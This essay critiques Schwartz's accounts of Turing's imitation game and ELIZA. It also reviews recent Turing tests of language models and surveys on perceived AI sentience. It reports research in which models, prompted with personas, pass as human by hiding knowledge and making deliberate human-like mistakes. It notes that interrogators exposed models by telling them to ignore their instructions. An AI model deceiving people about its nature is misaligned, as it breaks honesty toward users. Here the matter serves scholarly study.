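Near the end of his essay for IEEE Spectrum, Schwartz quotes Turing as saying that the idea of intelligence is "emotional rather than mathematical". The next sentence of the quotation says that our own state of mind and training influence whether we regard something as intelligent. Schwartz prints the two sentences as one continuous statement and doesn't name the source, so a reader would probably look for them in the 1950 paper. But they come from *Intelligent Machinery*, a report Turing wrote in 1948 for the National Physical Laboratory, and are about twenty pages apart in Copeland's edition.

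The first sentence comes from a discussion of objections to machine intelligence, in which Turing explains why people resist the idea. He thought some objections were "purely emotional" and could hardly be refuted by argument, but that he couldn't ignore them altogether because the idea of intelligence was itself emotional. Gonçalves notes that Turing expected building the machines to help persuade the critics.

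The second sentence comes from the report's last section, "Intelligence as an emotional concept". Turing says that we are not tempted to see intelligence in something if we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if it seems to have no plan. Two people could therefore disagree about the same object because one of them had worked out its rules. He then describes an early version of the imitation game, in which a judge plays chess against a person and against a "paper machine", a person who works out moves by following written rules. He says that the judge might find it hard to tell the two opponents apart, and that he had tried a similar experiment.

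The heading makes it reasonable to connect the two sentences, so Schwartz hasn't reversed Turing's meaning. But running them together loses the difference between prejudice against machines and an observer's knowledge of how a machine works. Turing also writes in the second sentence that the judge's state of mind matters "as much" as the properties of the object, so those properties still matter a great deal.

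### A provocation, an experiment or a criterion

Schwartz contrasts a philosophical provocation with a practical test. Gonçalves makes a more detailed case for something like the provocation, arguing that the game was a thought experiment that grew out of Turing's disputes with three colleagues.

The physicist Douglas Hartree insisted that computers could do only what their operators told them to do. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in a June 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet out of emotions it felt. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess as a test because its rules could be fully specified. According to Gonçalves, Turing moved from chess to conversation partly to meet Polanyi's objection and partly because Jefferson considered speech the mark of human intelligence. Turing and Jefferson were still arguing in January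 1952, when the BBC recorded them in a discussion described in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

Gonçalves also suggests why the game has a man and a woman. Jefferson had ridiculed some mechanical tortoises by imagining that a real tortoise placed beside one would find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". Turing's game likewise puts an impostor beside a genuine member of the group. The suggestion is ingenious, but the evidence is circumstantial, because Turing quotes Jefferson's lecture without mentioning the tortoises.

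It is still better than the evidence for Schwartz's "Victorian parlor amusement". cs4fn, a popular computing site, also states that Turing drew on a Victorian parlour game called the Imitation Game, and Bishop (2010), in *The Imitation Game*, more cautiously calls the game "Victorian-esque". Turing mentions no earlier game. People may well have played a similar game at parties, but that wouldn't show that he borrowed it or that it was Victorian.

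Gonçalves points out that Turing kept changing the players, from man and woman to machine and woman, machine and man, and two machines. He compares this to a physicist imagining a stone falling from greater and greater heights until it is as far away as the moon. A thought experiment of this kind doesn't need a fixed number of judges.

But a thought experiment can also describe something to be tried. Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from "waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment described". Gonçalves treats this as rhetoric, because Turing had just called two of his own analogies "recitations tending to produce belief". The simpler explanation is that Turing knew his analogies proved little and wanted a result to replace them. He had some reason to take an experiment seriously, because he had already tried the game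 with chess.

There is also good evidence that Turing meant success in the game to count as a sign of thought. He called it a "criterion", and in his answer to Jefferson he explained why a sceptic should accept it. If the only way to know that a machine thinks is to be that machine, then the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man, and each of us would have to doubt that anyone else thinks. To avoid this, we normally follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and Turing hoped that Jefferson would rather accept the game than give up the convention. This argument doesn't prove that a successful machine thinks, since we also know that other people have brains like our own. But it concerns what judges ought to conclude, which Schwartz leaves out when he describes their willingness to accept a machine.

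### How much depends on the judge

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot has worked out a way for the game to be a real criterion and still depend on the judge. She thinks Turing regarded intelligence as response-dependent. Colour is a common example of such a concept. On one view, something is red if and only if it looks red to normal observers in normal light. For computers, Proudfoot attributes this condition to Turing:

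A computer thinks if, in the actual world, an average interrogator finds it intelligent in an unrestricted imitation game.

The condition uses "if" rather than "only if" because Turing allowed that a thinking machine might lose. The phrase "in the actual world" excludes Shannon and McCarthy's look-up table.

Proudfoot's main argument is that the game measures whether the interrogator makes a mistake, which would be a strange way to measure behaviour alone. An examiner interested only in the machine's abilities could give it tasks without hiding it or asking it to deceive anyone. Her reading also explains why Turing could call the question whether a machine can succeed in the game a variant of the question whether machines can think. The two questions look quite different unless an observer's response is part of what we mean by thinking.

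Peter Millican replies that Turing may have been warning against emotional judgements, not basing intelligence on them. Proudfoot answers that Turing used "emotional" in several ways, applying it to irrational objections, to the concept of intelligence, and to signals of pleasure and pain in a learning machine. She adds that if seeing intelligence in a machine were merely a bias, it would be odd to design a game around it. Her distinction is sound, but the 1948 passage can also be read as a description of how people judge intelligence, not a claim that their judgements make something intelligent.

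Gonçalves objects that a subjective concept gives engineers nothing to build, and that they could satisfy it with tricks. Proudfoot replies that a judgement can depend on human responses and still be objective, meaning free from personal bias. The game hides the machine's appearance and has the interrogator question a human alongside it. These rules protect against bias better than against tricks. Goostman's judges also talked to humans, and the program still fooled a third of them, although five minutes with a weak program was much less demanding than the test Proudfoot and Dennett had in mind.

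Ball reports that speakers at a 2025 Royal Society meeting for the paper's 75th anniversary were fairly unanimous in calling the test "pretty meaningless". The computer scientist Alan Kay argued that people respond instinctively to a lifelike puppet even when they know it is made of wood. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, said that imitation is not the essence of intelligence, and Sarah Dillon, a professor of English, warned that Turing was often joking.

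Kay agrees with Schwartz that the judge matters, but treats the judge's response as an error. Ball concludes that Turing misjudged how readily people see minds in things. But Turing noticed this tendency in 1948, when he wrote that playing chess against a paper machine felt like playing "something alive". Proudfoot argues that Turing's three-player game controls for it, since an interrogator who is too generous will be generous to both players. She adds that interrogators in early Loebner contests were so afraid of being fooled that they would rather mistake a human for a machine. The speakers' criticism therefore applies more clearly to ordinary conversations with a chatbot than to Turing's game.

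Schwartz's claim that intelligence is socially constructed needs more support than his claim about judges. Shlomo Danziger comes close to it when he reads Turing as saying that a machine is intelligent if society perceives it as intelligent. Proudfoot rejects this reading, although she gives the judge a large role. Turing dismissed the idea of using a Gallup poll to decide whether machines can think, and he complained that people stop calling an ability "thinking" once they learn how a machine does it. A suitable judge under controlled conditions might recognise intelligence that the public denied.

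Schwartz also thought Turing "seemed to suggest" that intelligence can't be programmed into a machine. But Turing estimated that sixty people, each writing a thousand digits of program a day, as he did, might finish the job in fifty years if they wasted nothing. That is about 1.1 billion digits, close to the storage he expected the game to need. He wanted a faster method, so he proposed teaching the machine instead.

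## ELIZA and later chatbots

In November 2019, Schwartz published an essay in IEEE Spectrum about ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum, a German American computer scientist at MIT, built between 1964 and 1966. The essay describes Weizenbaum's concern as people talked to the program at length and confided in it. According to Schwartz, this made Weizenbaum question Turing's proposal about machine intelligence. But many of ELIZA's users knew they were typing to a computer, which put them in a very different position from the interrogator in Turing's game.

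### How ELIZA worked

The user typed a sentence on an electric typewriter connected to a mainframe. ELIZA searched the sentence for a keyword, applied a rule for that keyword, and printed the result. One rule turned "I am" followed by anything into "How long have you been" followed by the same words, so "I am unhappy" could produce "How long have you been unhappy?" The rule would have worked the same way on a nonsense word. If ELIZA found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase such as "please go on", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. Schwartz says the illusion took about 200 lines of code.

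The best-known set of rules imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who lets the client lead the conversation. Weizenbaum wanted a speaker whose ignorance would not seem odd. He later explained that a psychiatrist can ask a patient about the fishing fleet in San Francisco without anybody wondering why the psychiatrist doesn't already know about it. In 1984 he said that if he had thought for another ten minutes, he might have come up with a bartender. Eugene Goostman's age and nationality similarly helped explain that program's ignorance.

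Schwartz calls ELIZA the first chatbot, but Weizenbaum may not have intended it as one. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for studying how people and machines converse, including how they misinterpret each other. He cites the title of Weizenbaum's 1966 paper, which describes ELIZA as a program "for the study of" such communication. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), who include Shrager, give further evidence in a post about their book *Inventing ELIZA*. They found the original code in MIT's archives in 2021 and have documented at least five versions of the program. The therapist was a script called DOCTOR. Other scripts taught mathematics, discussed a poet's work and parodied Richard Nixon.

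Schwartz is therefore describing ELIZA running one script, DOCTOR. His label still seems fair for what the program did with that script, whatever Weizenbaum built it for. But DOCTOR was the script best suited to getting people to confide, so we can't infer from reactions to it how people would have treated ELIZA as a mathematics tutor.

### Weizenbaum and his secretary

In Schwartz's account, students and colleagues became attached to ELIZA after brief conversations and still felt close to it after Weizenbaum explained that it understood nothing. His secretary's reaction troubled him most. She had watched him work on the program for months, yet she insisted that he leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Smithsonian magazine gives a milder version, which it presents as Weizenbaum's later recollection, in which she "asked" him to leave.

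Neither account names the secretary or gives her side, so we know what she did from Weizenbaum but can't tell what she believed. She may have felt that ELIZA understood her, or she may just not have wanted her employer to read what she was typing, as with a diary. The anecdote is good evidence that someone would confide in a program she knew was a machine, but much weaker evidence that she thought it had a mind.

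Schwartz also writes that Weizenbaum "called this the Eliza effect", but it isn't clear who coined the name. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which Schwartz misnames *Computing Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum wrote that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Smithsonian magazine says only that the phenomenon is now called the "Eliza effect".

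The claim that ELIZA made Weizenbaum doubt Turing is partly right. Weizenbaum was already sceptical in 1962, when he published a short article, "How to make a computer appear intelligent". It described a simple strategy for gomoku, a board game resembling Go, that could "create and maintain a wonderful illusion of spontaneity". Shrager says the article opens with a caustic attack on AI, and that the Turing test had little to do with ELIZA as Weizenbaum conceived it. Weizenbaum therefore already knew that a program could look cleverer than it was. But by his own account, he was surprised by how strongly people responded to ELIZA, and this led him to think about the relationship between individuals and computers.

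### Identification and attribution

Turing's interrogator has to identify a hidden player, but the secretary who used ELIZA knew it was a machine. If she made a mistake, it was to credit the machine with understanding or feeling anyway. Schwartz writes that the simulation of intelligence "was enough to fool people", which covers both her mistake and that of an interrogator who takes a machine for a human.

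Either mistake can occur without the other. A judge may take a program for a human after a conversation about the weather, without having thought about its mind. ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the biologist Richard Dawkins suggested that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, may be conscious. He knew he was talking to a chatbot, so a Turing test, which records only whether a judge takes a program for a human, would not have captured his opinion.

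Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that some subjects had been "very hard to convince that Eliza (with its present script) is not human". They seem to have had trouble identifying it as a program, but he hadn't set up a controlled comparison with a person. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that people inadvertently came to treat ELIZA as a candidate for the Turing test, and that Weizenbaum objected. PARRY, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby's simulation of a patient with paranoia, did face explicit tests of whether people could tell it from a human.

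### Turing tests of language models

Jones and Bergen (2026) have since given ELIZA a proper Turing test alongside much newer programs. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first circulated in 2025, interrogators exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen. After at most five minutes, the interrogators had to say which was the person. The players were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Together they played 1,023 games.

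Most of the AI systems were large language models, which generate text from patterns learnt from huge amounts of writing. Some received only a basic prompt, which gave them some background information and told them to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a "persona" prompt to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers included ELIZA to check that the interrogators could recognise a weak program. In a later study with 205 Prolific participants, every game lasted 15 minutes, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

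| System | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 21% | not tested |

Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if interrogators did no better than chance (50 per cent) at telling it from a person. All three models with the persona passed, and interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they chose the real person.

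With the popular pass mark of 30 per cent, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa would have passed even with the basic prompt, although interrogators correctly identified the human more than 60 per cent of the time. ELIZA, a 1960s program, would have come close among the Prolific participants, who picked it as the human 27 per cent of the time, so reaching that mark is weak evidence of intelligence.

Yet ELIZA's results are also awkward for Schwartz's essay, which says that the program demonstrated "convincing communication" between a human and a machine. When interrogators could compare it directly with a person, about four in five recognised it as the machine. Those who took ELIZA for the human often did so because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. One thought it was sarcastic, and another didn't think an AI would be so rude. Weizenbaum's users, by contrast, confided in it as a sympathetic listener,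 so its fame owes more to the qualities people attributed to it than to successful imitation of a person.

The results for the language models fit Schwartz's view of judges better. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA, though it was a far more capable program. The persona changed how the model presented itself without giving it new knowledge. No machine can be more human than the people it plays against, so GPT-4.5's 73 per cent must partly reflect what interrogators expected a human to sound like. Jones and Bergen similarly suggest that the test measures how closely a player's behaviour matches the interrogator's idea of a human, or how far it departs from the interrogator's idea of an AI.

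Interrogators also seldom tested intelligence the way Turing imagined. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Some of their most accurate verdicts were based on a player not knowing something that any AI should know. A modern model therefore has to hide how much it knows, as Turing's machine did by making deliberate errors. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models were winning partly by making human mistakes.

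Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks of style could not be enough for the models to win, because a machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. This argument would be strong if interrogators used reliable clues, but an experiment in Finland suggests that they often don't.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, which they expected to be harder for it than English. Each of 36 judges sent written questions to a person and the model and saw both answers together. By the end, 17 judges had identified the human correctly, 16 had got it wrong and three were undecided. They also gave a verdict and their reasons after each question. When they relied on language, most often colloquial Finnish, wrong verdicts exceeded right ones by 35 percentage points. One judge cited a missing comma and a colloquial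 word form. Judges did better when they looked for signs of a personal history or tested the known limits of language models.

Superficial style can thus often persuade judges that a program is human, even when they compare it with a real person. But the study was small, and its final result doesn't rule out that Finnish judges in general would be right about two-thirds of the time.

The Finnish experiment also weakens one objection to the earlier results, because a newer model could apparently work out for itself how to seem human. Jones and Bergen had written the persona themselves after trying several prompts, so they deserved some of the credit for the imitation. Bergen said the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out what this required. Segersven and Henttonen instead gave ChatGPT the description of the experiment that human players received and asked it to write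 its own role prompt, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers.

None of these experiments is the demanding test that Dennett defended. Fifteen minutes is still short, and Jones and Bergen suggest trying expert judges, longer conversations and rewards for accuracy. Interrogators in their five-minute games were most accurate when they typed nonsense or used tricks such as telling the model to ignore its instructions. Few did, so better judges might lower the models' scores.

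Schwartz's suggestion that the Turing test reveals whether we are willing to accept a machine as intelligent has a further problem. An interrogator who chooses GPT-4.5 as the human believes it is a person, so the choice doesn't show whether the interrogator would credit it with intelligence after learning that it is a machine. Finding that out requires asking people about machines they know to be machines.

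### Surveys of perceived minds

Survey estimates of how many people believe AI is sentient vary widely with the wording of the question. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report on a nationally representative sample of 1,099 American adults, surveyed in November and December 2024. Asked whether sentient robots or AIs exist, 17 per cent said yes, 45 per cent no and 38 per cent were not sure. A year earlier, in the same series of surveys, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) found that about one in five believed some AI was sentient, as reported in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*

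People express more doubt when asked for a probability. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 American adults in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as having perceptions, and feelings such as pleasure and pain, from one's own point of view. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that any AI system already had it, and the median among 582 AI researchers was 1 per cent.

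Questions about degrees or impressions give much higher figures. In a survey of 300 Americans described in University of Waterloo's *Is AI Conscious?*, two-thirds credited tools like ChatGPT with some degree of consciousness, however small. Zarinah Agnew, research director of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), reports that in a 2025 survey of 1,023 people from about 70 countries, 36.3 per cent said they had experienced moments when AI seemed "genuinely conscious or understanding". CIP's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* overstates this result when it says that one in three people believed their AI "showed consciousness", because a person who had once felt that a chatbot understood a question could truthfully have said yes.

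The surveys therefore support a limited version of Schwartz's point. Some people do attribute minds to what they know are machines, and a much larger group is unsure. His essay also reports Weizenbaum's fear that humanity would suffer from a collective delusion, but in the representative survey more than twice as many people denied that sentient AI exists as affirmed it. "Delusion" may also be too broad a word. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) argues that such attributions go beyond the available evidence but may express quite different mental states, not all of which deserve blame.

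It is also unclear whether familiarity with AI makes people more likely to see a mind in it. In the survey of 300 Americans, people who used ChatGPT more attributed more consciousness to it, according to the University of Waterloo. Talking to ChatGPT may encourage this belief, or people who already see a mind in it may enjoy talking to it. Pauketat and colleagues found the opposite pattern among 1,510 Prolific users. These users were over twice as likely as the representative sample to have talked with an AI or robot, but less likely to believe that sentient AI existed (11 per cent did). They were also better educated and less religious, so experience may not explain the difference.

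In the CIP's 2025 surveys, 42.8 per cent of people turned to AI for emotional support or personal issues at least once a week, while only 36.3 per cent had ever found it conscious or understanding. If the two figures describe similar groups of people, some users must confide in chatbots without finding them conscious or understanding, as Weizenbaum's secretary may have done.

The share of people who use chatbots for emotional support or companionship depends on the group surveyed. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, and The Next Web reports that only 10 per cent of them used chatbots for emotional support and 4 per cent for companionship.

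### Facebook's bots and Tay

People can also form an exaggerated idea of a machine without ever talking to it. Schwartz wrote about this in *The Guardian* in 2018, before his series for IEEE Spectrum. Facebook researchers had trained bots to negotiate with each other, and some of the bots' messages became garbled English. News reports said the machines had invented their own language. The blog post *The unhinged discourse around AI* quotes Schwartz's account of how Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, was frustrated to see "interesting-ish research" become "sensationalized crap". Lipton blamed an "AI misinformation epidemic" driven by the pursuit of clicks. Schwartz reported that a growing number of researchers feared such stories would create unrealistic expectations and so damage the field.

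The article identifies journalists as a cause that the ELIZA essay leaves out. Readers of those stories were not talking to a bot, so their mistake came from the reporting and not from any tendency to see minds in conversation. Schwartz followed the ELIZA essay with one on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learnt from Twitter users in 2016, with disastrous results.

### The abilities of newer models

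Schwartz ends his ELIZA essay with Weizenbaum's message that machines were not as smart as people often said, and that they were never really listening. Weizenbaum had died in 2008, and Schwartz was writing three years before ChatGPT came out. But newer models can do a great deal that ELIZA could not. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who counts Weizenbaum as a key influence, told Smithsonian magazine that comparing modern chatbots to ELIZA was like comparing a 747 to the Wright brothers' plane. Similarly, Bergen said of the Turing test that AI already answers many questions faster and more accurately than people.

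This reply is right about intelligence in the practical sense. Anyone who thought ELIZA understood "I am unhappy" was mistaken, because the rule worked equally well on nonsense. But people who credit a current model with knowledge or skill are often right, so the ELIZA effect can't explain every favourable judgement of a chatbot. Agnew found that 54.3 per cent of respondents would find learning and adaptation over time convincing evidence of consciousness, against 36.5 per cent for statements of empathy. On those figures, ELIZA's expressions of sympathy would have convinced relatively few people that it was conscious.

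Skill doesn't show that a machine feels anything. Dreksler and colleagues found that most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or judge, or to write a complex book. Most AI researchers didn't think so for any of the tasks on the list. People who assume such work requires subjective experience may credit models with feelings as the models get better at it, even without new evidence of feeling.

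Weizenbaum argued on moral grounds in 1976 that there were "certain tasks which computers ought not be made to do", whether or not they could do them, and he later called computerised psychiatry "an obscene idea". His former colleague John McCarthy disagreed, saying that using programs as psychotherapists "would be moral if it would cure people". A Turing test could not settle that dispute, because a program might pass for a therapist without helping its patients.
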